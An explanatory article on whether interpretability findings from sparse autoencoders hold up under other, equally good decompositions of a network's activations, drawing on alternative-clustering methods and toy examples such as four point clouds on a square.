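# Testing an interpretability finding against other, equally good decompositions of the same network

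## Feature decompositions and the doubt about the choice of basis

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what quantities trained neural networks compute between input and output, and how those quantities produce the networks' behaviour. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes too many quantities for anyone to interpret directly. Researchers therefore split the network's internal state into parts called features, attach descriptions to them (such as "French text"), and state their findings in terms of these features. There is usually more than one way to make the split, and a finding that holds under one may fail under another. Researchers can check, at least partly, how much of a finding comes from the network and how much from the method by looking for a very different split that works equally well.

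### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer has a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length *m*, called the activation at that layer and position. In the models discussed below, *m* is a few thousand.

A basis for an *m*-dimensional activation space is a set of *m* fixed directions whose weighted sums reach every point in the space. Each activation can be written as such a sum in only one way. An activation's stored numbers are already its weights in one basis, the coordinate axes, but there are infinitely many other bases. An overcomplete dictionary has more than *m* directions, so the same activation can be written exactly in infinitely many ways, and choosing one requires a further rule.

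Researchers first used single neurons as the basis, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and it can tolerate the overlaps because only a few features are present at any one time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the move away from neurons, as its title indicates.

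How much the axes matter depends on the part of the network. Inside a layer's feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes affect the computation. The residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such operation, so researchers who study it have no default basis.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding better directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations collected from the large one. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into *n* feature strengths *z*, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of *h*:

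$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so no strength is ever negative. The matrix *D* is the dictionary. It has *n* columns, usually many more than *m*, and a feature is one column $d_i$ together with its strength $z_i$ on each input. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the following loss small on average over the collected activations:

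$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \text{with every } \|d_i\| = 1$$

The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, grows with every feature's strength and pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but Barez and colleagues explain that the loss does not simply count them because the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. They also explain that the columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every strength and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity.

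Newer designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths on each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any strength below it. These designs all keep the one-step encoder, whereas classical dictionary learning searches for the best *z* for every activation. One reason is speed, and Bricken and colleagues also suggest that an iterative search might be too strong and find features that the network itself cannot access.

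### Two numbers for quality

Researchers usually judge an SAE first by L0, the average number of active features per token, and by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the common formula for explained variance, where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation:

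$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Suppose a layer with two neurons has activations (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 1) on four inputs. The dictionary consists of the two axes, and a threshold sets any feature strength below 2 to zero. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) are reconstructed exactly, with one active feature each. The two weaker ones are reconstructed as (0, 0), with no active features. L0, the average number of active features per input, is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The mean activation is (1, 1), the squared distances from it add up to 12, and the squared errors add up to 2, so explained variance is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. Without the threshold, L0 and explained variance both rise to 1. Real SAEs face the same tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy at a larger scale. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes dictionaries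 for current open models with hundreds of active features out of some 10,000 to 100,000. Any analysis that works through the features leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses.

Explained variance can be misleading. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it from the variance of the error, so a constant offset doesn't lower the score. On the four toy inputs, that version gives 0.875 instead of 0.83. More seriously, one direction can dominate the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in some models up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary for such a model can score 99.96% and still leave a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Two dictionaries with the same excellent score may therefore both be poor on nearly everything a researcher cares about.

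### Why reconstruction cannot choose

Give the toy layer some meaning. Suppose the first axis stands for French text and the second for questions, and add a fifth input, a French question, at (2, 2). The two axes rebuild all five inputs exactly. Now turn both axes by 45 degrees, so that one new direction points along the diagonal and the other at right angles to it. The input (3, 0) becomes 2.12 times the diagonal direction minus 2.12 times the other, and again the sum is exact. The same goes for every input and every angle. If *R* is a rotation and $R^\top$ undoes it, then

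$$h = Dz = (DR)(R^\top z)$$

and the dictionary *DR* makes precisely the same reconstruction as *D*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a 45-degree turn to show how far appearances depend on the coordinate system: after the turn each neuron responds to both features, yet the feature directions are still at right angles and no information has gone missing. Reconstruction error is blind to the choice of basis. Anything that does choose has to come from somewhere else.

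The table compares three dictionaries on the five inputs. Total strength is the quantity that the L1 penalty charges for, averaged over the inputs.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | L0 | Total strength | Negative strengths needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two axes | 1 | 1.2 | 2.40 | no |
| The axes turned by 45° | 1 | 1.8 | 2.83 | yes |
| The two axes plus the diagonal | 1 | 1.0 | 2.17 | no |

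On data like these, the original axes are clearly better than the turned ones. The turned axes are less sparse, because they use two features for inputs that need only one. They also violate the ban on negative strengths. If the strength of −2.12 becomes zero, (3, 0) is reconstructed as (1.5, 1.5). A larger dictionary could avoid this error by including each direction and its opposite, but it would still use two features where the original axes use one.

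The last row is more troubling because the features we find depend on the size of the dictionary, even though the activations are identical. With room for a third direction, the best-scoring dictionary includes the diagonal, and the network appears to have a dedicated feature for French questions, which it doesn't appear to have when there is room for only two. The network may treat French questions as a unit of their own, but we can't determine that from these five vectors.

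The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis, which picks perpendicular directions in order of variance, gives a complete basis and so rebuilds activations perfectly. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes it as a baseline and reports an L0 close to the full width of the layer. People prefer SAEs to that baseline for their sparsity rather than their reconstruction.

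Sparsity can also be imposed in different ways, and the choice of encoder partly determines what kinds of feature an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common SAE encoders can all be read as moving a vector to the nearest point of an allowed set, with a different set for each design. For a plain ReLU encoder, the set is all vectors without negative entries, which suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. For TopK, it is all such vectors with at most *k* non-zero entries, which suits concepts that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. An SAE can miss concepts whose shape doesn't suit its encoder.

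### An example finding

Take a finding of a common type: *this feature represents French text and drives French output*. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a real counterpart. They took ready-made SAEs for three open models and scored each feature by its mean strength on one language minus its mean strength on nine others. The features with the highest scores for French are the French features, which covers "represents". For "drives", they removed the feature's direction *d* from the activation as the model ran,

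$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h) \qquad (\text{with } \|d\| = 1)$$

and found that the model's predictions got much worse on French text and mostly not on other languages. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) works in the opposite direction and adjusts a few selected features to change the language the model writes in. Language features of this sort are still in use for steering, for example in *LangFIR* (2026).

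These models clearly hold information about French, but it is less clear that this particular feature is what carries it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the content of a representation (here, French) from its vehicle, the internal item that carries the content (here, the direction *d*). A second dictionary might keep the content but give it a different vehicle, or several. Deng and colleagues report layers where removing two French features together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and layers where the second French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish. A single dictionary cannot show whether the network has two French features or one that the dictionary split, or whether it has a shared French-and-Spanish feature or two separate features that the dictionary merged.

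Removing *d* shows that something along *d* matters for French. But the directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so removing *d* also removes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with *d*. Removing a nearby direction from a different dictionary might have a similar effect. The intervention is therefore good evidence about a region of the space, but much weaker evidence that *d* is a unit of the network.

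### What counts as an artefact

A finding is an artefact of the method if it follows from the constraints used to select the dictionary (sparsity, non-negativity, dictionary size, the form of the encoder) and does not hold in other decompositions that fit the same activations equally well.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. "No input has more than *k* active features" meets both, because it follows directly from the design of a TopK SAE and fails for other kinds of SAE. The toy feature for French questions also qualifies if one accepts an L0 of 1.2 as just as good as an L0 of 1.0, a judgement that researchers have to make openly. A finding that no constraint implied may also fail in a second dictionary, which counts against it but is a different fault. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point do not learn all the same features, so the finding may have depended on the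 starting point of the first dictionary.

This argument does not assume that a network has one true set of features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are real parts of a model or a convenient description after the fact, and Williams and colleagues argue that several decompositions may be legitimate, each for its own purpose. Someone who accepts several decompositions still needs to know which statements about the network depend on the choice among them. They may need to know this even more, because they cannot expect better methods to converge on a single right decomposition.

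The test is modeled on alternative clustering, a branch of data analysis that looks for a second grouping of a dataset that is good but unlike the first. The researcher searches for a second dictionary that fits the same activations within a stated tolerance but differs, according to a stated measure, from the dictionary behind the finding. They then restate the finding in terms of the second dictionary and check whether it still holds.

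## How a second, dissimilar clustering is found

A clustering divides a dataset into groups, called clusters, whose members lie close together. The most common method, k-means, takes the number of clusters *k* from the user and looks for the division with the smallest average squared distance between each point and the mean of its cluster. This average, like an SAE's training loss, is a single number to minimize, and the algorithm returns one clustering even if many others would score nearly as well.

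Qi and Davidson (2009), in *A Principled and Flexible Framework for Finding Alternative Clusterings*, ask whether, given a clustering π with score *f*(π) under an objective function *f*, there is another clustering π′ that differs from π and for which *f*(π′) ≈ *f*(π). In one of their examples, an analyst clusters loan applications to find the bad loans, but the clusters fall along racial lines, so the analyst wants a different grouping that is just as good. Wu, Ioannidis and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Spectral Method for Alternative Clustering*, give the example of photographs of faces, which can be grouped by person or by pose.

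### Four clouds on a square

The standard toy case, which Qi and Davidson also use, has four round clouds of points at the corners of a square. The existing clustering has two clusters, the top two clouds and the bottom two. Let the clouds have equal numbers of points, centres at (±*c*, ±*c*) and variance *s*² in each direction. The mean of the top cluster lies midway between the two top clouds, and the average squared distance of a point from its cluster's mean is

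$$c^2 + 2s^2$$

The *c*² term is the squared horizontal distance from a cloud's centre to that midpoint, and each of the two directions adds *s*² of scatter. A left/right split has the same error because it is the top/bottom split turned by 90 degrees. Pairing the clouds diagonally is worse because it puts both cluster means at the centre of the square, which raises the error to 2*c*² + 2*s*². So there are two equally good pairings, and a method that starts from one should find the other.

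### How different is different?

The usual measures of difference count pairs of points. Let $N_{11}$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, $N_{00}$ the number that share one in neither, and $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ the numbers that share one only in the first or only in the second. Bae, Bailey and Dong (2010), in *A Clustering Comparison Measure Using Density Profiles*, list the two most popular formulas:

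$$\text{Rand} = \frac{N_{11}+N_{00}}{N_{11}+N_{10}+N_{01}+N_{00}}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{10}+N_{01}}$$

If each of the four clouds has 50 points, 4,900 of the 19,900 pairs lie within a single cloud and stay together under both splits. Another 5,000 stay together only under the top/bottom split, 5,000 only under the left/right split, and 5,000 (the diagonal pairs) under neither. The Rand index is 9,900/19,900, or about 0.497, and the Jaccard index is about 0.33. As the number of points per cloud grows, the two values approach 1/2 and 1/3.

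The top/bottom and left/right splits are statistically independent, even though their Rand index is 1/2. Knowing that a point is at the top gives no information about whether it is on the left. *How to “Alternatize” a Clustering Algorithm* (Hossain, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) treats such independence as the ideal for an alternative clustering. In its 200-point example, every cluster of one clustering shares exactly 50 points with every cluster of the other. The Rand index of independent clusterings rises with the number of clusters, reaching 0.82 with ten equal clusters in each, because most pairs of points are then apart in both.

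The adjusted Rand index removes this baseline. If *E* is the Rand index one would expect from random clusterings with the same cluster sizes, then

$$\text{adjusted Rand} = \frac{\text{Rand} - E}{1 - E}$$

Identical clusterings score 1, and independent ones score 0 on average (Kontonasios and De Bie, 2013, *Subjectively interesting alternative clusterings*). The two splits of the 200 points score −0.005, and this score approaches 0 as the number of points in each cloud grows.

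Even the adjusted index can mislead, because it measures only which points are grouped together. Bae and colleagues draw a reference clustering and two alternatives that each place five points differently. Both alternatives have a Rand index of 0.44 with the reference, although one keeps the reference's cluster shapes and centres far better than the other. A low score can also come from a change of scale. Splitting every cluster into ten pieces separates most of the pairs that were together, but the result is only a finer version of the old clustering. Cui, Fern and Dy, in *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization* (2007), make this point about hierarchical clustering, whose levels differ only in granularity. They want different views to be able to separate points that were grouped together and group points that were separate.

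### Two shortcuts that fail

One way to look for a second, dissimilar clustering is to run many algorithms, or one algorithm many times, and keep whatever looks different, but nothing in this procedure pushes the second result away from the first. Bae and Bailey, in *COALA* (2006), also object that nobody knows in advance which algorithms to run or how many, that the results may be near copies of each other, and that someone still has to sift through them afterwards. Scoring the results for quality and difference is hard, and the repeated runs waste time.

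They tried the plan on four synthetic datasets, each built to contain two clusterings. They ran k-means three times from different random starting points and kept the best pair of results. This recovered the expected clusterings in two of the datasets. In the third it produced a wrong clustering, and in the fourth it found the same clustering twice. Three runs are few, but even with more, repeatedly getting the same answer is only weak evidence that no other good answer exists.

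The other shortcut is to turn the old clustering into rules and then reverse them, but the reversed rules can contradict each other. A must-link rule puts two points in the same cluster, and a cannot-link rule keeps them apart. Qi and Davidson take six points in the clusters {a, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}. Must-links within each pair and cannot-links for c–d, c–e and d–f are enough to fix this clustering. When all six rules are reversed, c must join d and e, and d must join f, so all four points share a cluster. But e and f must also be apart, so no clustering obeys the reversed rules.

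The same contradiction arises for any two points *x* and *y* from one old cluster and a point *z* from another. Reversing every rule forces *z* to join both *x* and *y*, which puts *x* and *y* in the same cluster, but the reversed rules also require *x* and *y* to be apart. Even when the rules don't contradict each other, finding a clustering that obeys them is NP-complete if they include cannot-links, so an exact search is generally infeasible for large datasets.

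Keeping only the cannot-links avoids the contradiction but requires far too many clusters. Each new cluster could hold at most one point from each old cluster, so an old cluster of 100 points would have to be split across 100 new ones.

### Methods that start from the old clustering

COALA, the algorithm of Bae and Bailey, makes the cannot-links a preference rather than a law. It builds clusters from the bottom up:

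1. Record a cannot-link for every pair of points in the same old cluster.
2. Put each point in a cluster of its own.
3. Find the two closest clusters, measured by the average distance between their members, and call that distance $d_q$. Then find the two closest clusters whose merger would break no cannot-link, and call their distance $d_o$.
4. If $d_q/d_o \geq \omega$, merge the second pair. Otherwise merge the first.
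5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until as many clusters remain as the old clustering had. Once every possible merger breaks a cannot-link, just merge the closest pair.

The threshold ω lies between 0 and 1, and Bae and Bailey set it to 0.6. At that setting, COALA accepts a merger that follows the rules if its distance is at most 1.67 times the shortest available. Raising ω favours quality over difference.

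If the four clouds are far apart, the closest points are at first inside the same cloud, while any merger that obeys the rules would have to cross the wide gap between top and bottom. The ratio is therefore tiny, and COALA assembles the clouds. Once it has four whole clouds, the top left one is about as close to the bottom left as to the top right. The ratio is now near 1, and only the vertical merger obeys the rules, so the result is the left/right split. But when Kontonasios and De Bie ran COALA on an artificial dataset of four clusters with 25 points each, it returned a split that arguably overlapped more with the old one than its rivals' splits did. One possible reason is that with less separation, mergers across the gap start before the clouds are complete.

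The conditional information bottleneck, which Gondek and Hofmann introduced, replaces distances with information. Let *Y* stand for the features of the data points, *Z* for their old cluster labels and *C* for the new ones. As Bae and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts from random clusters and moves points between them to increase

$$I(C; Y \mid Z)$$

which is how much the new label reveals about a point's features to someone who already knows its old label. If *C* merely repeats *Z*, the value is zero. For the four clouds, the left/right split scores one bit. Unfortunately, so does the bad diagonal pairing: once you know that a point is at the top, its diagonal label also reveals whether it is on the left. The quantity rewards new information without requiring the new clusters to be compact, so compactness has to come from somewhere else. Qi and Davidson have a more practical complaint,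 that the method needs a model of the joint distribution of labels and features, which is difficult to build.

A geometric route is to delete from the data whatever the old clustering already captures. Cui and colleagues do this in two ways, both after shifting the data to have mean zero. In the first, each point *x* loses its component along the mean μ of its own cluster:

$$x' = x - \mu\,\frac{\mu^\top x}{\mu^\top \mu}$$

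In the second, they find the *k* − 1 directions that best capture how the cluster means differ, make them the columns of a matrix *A*, and remove all of them from every point with the projection

$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

They then cluster what is left, and can repeat the procedure for a third or fourth view. In the four-cloud case, the top and bottom means differ only vertically, so the vertical coordinate disappears and only the left-right difference remains. In their test on 500 points in four clusters, both methods gave this result and misplaced no points.

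However, deletion can remove every dimension of the data. If three clusters in a plane have means that form a triangle, those means span both dimensions, and the second method has nothing left to cluster. This fits Qi and Davidson's complaint that projection methods suit high-dimensional data but not low-dimensional data. Wu and colleagues add that orthogonal projection removes only linear dependence on the old clusters.

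Qi and Davidson squeeze the data instead of deleting from it. They look for a matrix *D* such that the transformed data *Y* = *DX* keep a distribution close to that of the original data *X*, while each point ends up near the means of the clusters it did *not* belong to. Under their assumptions the solution has a closed form. With $m_j$ for the mean of old cluster $C_j$ and *n* for the number of points,

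$$\tilde{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j:\,x_i \notin C_j} (x_i - m_j)(x_i - m_j)^\top, \qquad D = \tilde{\Sigma}^{-1/2}$$

The matrix $\tilde{\Sigma}$ records how far points lie from the other clusters' means, direction by direction, and *D* shrinks the data most in the directions where that distance is large. For their four clouds, starting from the top/bottom split, they obtain

$$\tilde{\Sigma} = \begin{bmatrix} 9.7419 & 0.1801 \\ 0.1801 & 36.6461 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} 0.3204 & -0.0010 \\ -0.0010 & 0.1652 \end{bmatrix}$$

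For a point in a top cloud, the "other" mean is the bottom one, which lies 2*c* below the cloud's centre and *c* to the side. The diagonal entries should therefore be about *c*² + *s*² and 4*c*² + *s*², which gives *c* ≈ 3 and *s*² ≈ 0.8. The off-diagonal entries are sampling noise.

*D* multiplies horizontal distances by 0.32 and vertical ones by only 0.17, so the square becomes a rectangle nearly twice as wide as high. In the original data, both splits have an error (the mean squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre) of about 10.5. In the transformed data, the error is about 1.02 for the top/bottom split and 0.35 for the left/right split, so k-means, or any other algorithm that relies on distances, will now select left/right. Qi and Davidson then measure the new clustering's quality on the original data, which is essential because its low error on the transformed data is partly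 a result of the transformation.

For clusters with curved shapes, Wu and colleagues use a method that learns a projection of the data and a new clustering together. It maximises the statistical dependence between the projected data and the new labels, minus a constant λ times the dependence between the projected data and the old labels. The dependence measure detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses. An earlier algorithm for this problem took roughly 46 hours on 624 face images, and their algorithm is up to 100,000 times faster.

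### Searching for several clusterings at once

All the methods so far hold one clustering fixed. In *Simultaneous Unsupervised Learning of Disparate Clusterings*, Jain, Meka and Dhillon (2008) look for two at the same time. Their first approach is a version of k-means that searches for two good clusterings with little correlation between them. Their second treats each data point as a sum of parts, with each part drawn from its own mixture of clusters. The four clouds fit this description: every point is a vertical part (high or low) plus a horizontal part (left or right) plus noise. A simultaneous search doesn't depend on a first clustering that may be poor. Its drawback for testing an existing result is that neither of the two clusterings need be the one being tested.

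Phillips, Raman and Venkatasubramanian (2011), in *Generating a Diverse Set of High-Quality Clusterings*, criticise step-by-step methods on other grounds. These methods depend heavily on the first clustering, and quality falls quickly as they add alternatives. They also penalise every clustering close to an earlier one, even though some of those may be interesting. The paper therefore treats quality and difference separately.

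The method first samples clusterings with probability proportional to their quality. The sampler goes through the points in random order, tries each point in every cluster, computes the quality of each result, and picks one at random, favoring better results. It discards the first 1,000 clusterings and keeps 4,000. Differences between clusterings matter only in the next step, which picks ten representatives one at a time, always choosing the clustering farthest from those already picked.

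With 90 photographs of ten people in nine poses, one representative roughly grouped the images by person and another by pose. The sampled clusterings were generally not as good as the reference clustering, reaching on average between 0.62 and 0.8 of its quality, depending on the dataset. On the Iris flower data, about three quarters of the sampled clusterings were far from even the nearest representative. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign of diversity, but it also means ten representatives summarise the good clusterings poorly.

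Another option is to choose the balance between quality and difference after the search. A clustering is Pareto-optimal if no other clustering is better in one respect without being worse in the other, and the set of all such clusterings is the Pareto front. Truong and Battiti, in *A Flexible Cluster-Oriented Alternative Clustering Algorithm for Choosing from the Pareto Front* (2015), approximate this front with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates by recombining whole clusters from existing ones. The user can then see how much quality is lost with each increase in difference before deciding how much loss to accept.

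### What difference costs

In the four-cloud example, a different clustering can be found that fits the data just as well, but on real data a different clustering usually fits worse. Qi and Davidson use a parameter *a* to control how strongly the new clustering is pushed away from the old one (*D* becomes $\tilde{\Sigma}^{-a/4}$, so the formula above is the case *a* = 2). They tried three values of *a* on four standard datasets. Each cell below gives the Jaccard index with the old clustering (lower means more different), then the k-means error on the original data (lower means better).

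| Dataset | Error of old clustering | *a* = 1.25 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 911 | 0.29; 407 | 0.28; 412 | 0.20; 822 |
| Ionosphere | 3,086 | 0.46; 2,716 | 0.47; 2,813 | 0.47; 3,126 |
| ESL | 1,374 | 0.13; 1,277 | 0.12; 1,514 | 0.10; 2,216 |
| Vehicle | 24 million | 0.22; 5.0 million | 0.19; 6.5 million | 0.16; 16 million |

On the glass data, pushing hardest for a dissimilar clustering lowers the Jaccard index from 0.29 to 0.20 and doubles the error. On the ionosphere data, pushing harder doesn't make the clusterings any more different, but it still raises the error by 15%.

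The alternatives often have a lower error than the old clustering, but the old clustering is just the class labels that come with each dataset, and nobody chose those labels to form compact clusters. Bae and Bailey also used class labels and were surprised that nearly all of their alternatives did better than the labels. A first decomposition that has already been optimised, such as an SAE, is much harder to beat.

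Bae and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 13 datasets, again with class labels as the old clustering. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its difference and its quality. Their algorithm, MAXIMUS, solves an integer program to make the new clusters' distribution along each feature as different as possible from the old one. It beat the conditional information bottleneck on 12 datasets but COALA on only 7. Its clear advantage over COALA was speed. On the slowest dataset, MAXIMUS took 47 seconds and COALA took almost 58 hours.

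A combined score of this kind suits exploration better than testing. Bae and colleagues say that MAXIMUS sometimes produced clusterings of lower quality and "compensated" with high dissimilarity. That trade-off is reasonable for someone who wants new ideas about a dataset, but a clustering whose quality falls below the tolerance can't serve as an *equally good* alternative, however different it is.

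### What a second good clustering means

Most researchers in this field would not say that a second clustering proves the first one wrong. Cui and colleagues ask why anyone should have to choose between them, and suggest that physicians and insurers may want different groupings of the same medical data. Hossain and colleagues describe the purpose as suggesting "varying viewpoints and differing hypotheses". Even the lender's racial clusters are really in the data, though they are no use for the lender's task.

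Bae and Bailey worry that a user who sees only one clustering can hardly judge whether it is appropriate, and an alternative gives that user something to compare it with. In the four-cloud example, finding an equally good left/right split contradicts the claim that the points form two groups, the high and the low, but not the weaker claim that they can be divided that way. The clouds were paired only because the number of clusters was set to two. With four clusters, each cloud becomes its own cluster and the clustering error per point falls from about 10.5 to about 1.5.

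## Where neural features differ from cluster memberships

K-means is a dictionary method in which the columns of *D* are the cluster means and the encoder gives a 1 to the nearest mean and a 0 to every other. The reconstruction of a point is the mean of its cluster, and the reconstruction error is the quantity that k-means minimises. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, set out this construction and treat the SAE as a generalisation of it. An SAE allows strengths other than 1 and more than one active unit.

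The second freedom matters more. K-means with 16,384 clusters divides the activation space into 16,384 regions. A TopK SAE with 16,384 features, two active at a time, can divide it into 134 million, one for each pair of features, with still only 16,384 directions to interpret. Budd and colleagues also derive the most accurate method of this general kind, which clusters the points and then fits separate directions inside each cluster. However, a coordinate in one cluster is unrelated to the same coordinate in another. An SAE trades some accuracy for features that can keep one meaning across all inputs.

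K-means does surprisingly well on real activations. In two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, k-means with roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explains 72 to 87% of the variance. Plain ReLU SAEs do about as well and better SAEs often pass 90%, but both use many active features for each activation, while k-means uses one cluster. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explains about 87%, against 95% for a TopK SAE with 32 active features. These figures come from quick, informal experiments, and a first, unchecked trial on random data gave 70 to 85%, so they may be weak evidence of clusters. Choosing one of 16,000 centres gives only about 14 bits of information, enough to explain at most about 4% of the variance of Gaussian data spread evenly over 512 dimensions. A high score therefore requires either real clusters or variance concentrated in a few directions,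 and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Several features at once

In the four-cloud example, the top/bottom and left/right splits are alternatives because k-means gives each point only one label. A dictionary with the directions up, down, left and right includes both splits, since it represents a point in the top right cloud exactly as some amount of up plus some amount of right. So a second good clustering of a network's activations is not evidence that a second good dictionary exists.

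Cannot-link rules also stop making sense for dictionaries, where they would prevent any new feature from being active on two inputs that shared an old one. For example, a French question about cooking and a French statement about cooking share the French feature, so the rule would forbid a cooking feature from being active on both, even though both are about cooking. A clustering records only whether two points are in the same cluster, but two activations can be alike in some respects and different in many others.

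The rule would also apply almost everywhere. If a dictionary has *n* features, *L* of them active on each input, and all features fire equally often and independently, two random inputs share *L*²/*n* features on average. With 32,768 features and 64 active, the average is 0.125, and about 12% of pairs share at least one feature. With 256 active, the average is 2, and about 86% of pairs share at least one. Real features fire at very unequal rates, which raises the average further. Because features vary in strength, someone must also decide whether two inputs share a feature when its strength is 5 on one and 0.1 on the other.

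Clustering has a version of this problem. Kriegel and Zimek point out in *Subspace Clustering, Ensemble Clustering, Alternative Clustering, Multiview Clustering* that the same objects can belong to two meaningful clusters in different subspaces, so a large overlap doesn't make either cluster redundant.

### Projection leaves nothing to decompose

In Cui and colleagues' two-dimensional test, each round of projection removed one direction, and no error remained after two rounds. An SAE's dictionary has far more columns than the activation has dimensions. When those columns span the whole space, projecting them out reduces every activation to zero in a single round.

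A gentler version removes from each activation only the features active on that input. For an activation of 4,096 numbers with 64 active features, this leaves at least 4,032 dimensions, but little of the variance if the SAE reconstructs well. Apart from a constant offset, the SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of the 64 feature directions, and projection removes the best possible sum of them, so what remains can't be larger than the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE explains 85% of the variance, at most 15% is left. A second dictionary trained on that remainder would describe what the first one missed, but it wouldn't show whether the first one divided up the other 85% correctly.

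Projection works for the four clouds because the two splits use different information. Two rival dictionaries have to capture largely the same information, so the second can't be found in what remains after removing the first.

### Features that split and combine

A broad feature in a small dictionary often breaks into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) that became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature splitting into features for commas, full stops and question marks.

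Splitting produces low match scores without real disagreement. Suppose each of the three finer directions combines the old punctuation direction with an equally large component perpendicular to it. Each finer direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the old one (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). If a third of the punctuation marks are commas, the comma feature is active on only a third of the old feature's inputs. A procedure that pairs each feature with its closest match may well report the punctuation feature as missing, even though the three finer features together cover the same inputs. After the split, we can still claim that the network represents punctuation, but not that it has one unit for punctuation.

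In a clustering, a mere refinement is easy to recognise because every new cluster lies inside an old one. It is harder to recognise in a dictionary, where features can develop gaps or combine. In feature absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary but stops being active wherever a more specific feature takes over, so the punctuation feature might be active on all punctuation except commas. Leask and colleagues illustrate combination with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features and uses two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. This "blue square" feature lies inside both "blue" and "square", and if it contains equal parts of two perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity with each is again 0.71. They also broke down a real feature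 for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, fame and Germany.

Feature strengths can sometimes show whether a combined feature is a good substitute for its parts. In the toy layer, where the first axis stood for French and the second for questions, the diagonal direction rebuilt the French question at (2, 2) perfectly. But it would rebuild another French question at (3, 1) as (2, 2), because a single direction fixes the ratio of French to question. If that ratio varies a lot across inputs, the combined feature loses accuracy, while the two separate features don't. Cluster labels can't provide this evidence because they have no strengths.

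Leask and colleagues use a more general check, in which they insert a feature from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Low similarity alone can't reliably separate these cases, and they had to set the similarity cutoff at 0.7 for one model and 0.4 for another.

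### Ambiguity in one corner of a dictionary

A dictionary can be well determined almost everywhere and arbitrary in one place. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a method in which this is easy to see. Their mixture of factor analyzers is a soft clustering that divides the activation space into regions and gives each region a centre $\mu$ and a few directions of its own, the columns of a matrix *W*:

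$$x = \mu + Wz + \text{noise}$$

The coordinates *z* follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction, so rotating the columns of *W* does not change the fit, just as rotating the axes did not change the toy layer's reconstruction. The data can determine the subspace that the columns span but not the columns themselves, which is called basis ambiguity. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per region, and ten perpendicular axes can rotate in 45 independent ways without changing the fit. Because of this ambiguity, they interpret the subspace as a whole. An SAE's sparsity requirement may remove the ambiguity, but only if the strengths inside the subspace are sparse enough to make some axes better than others.

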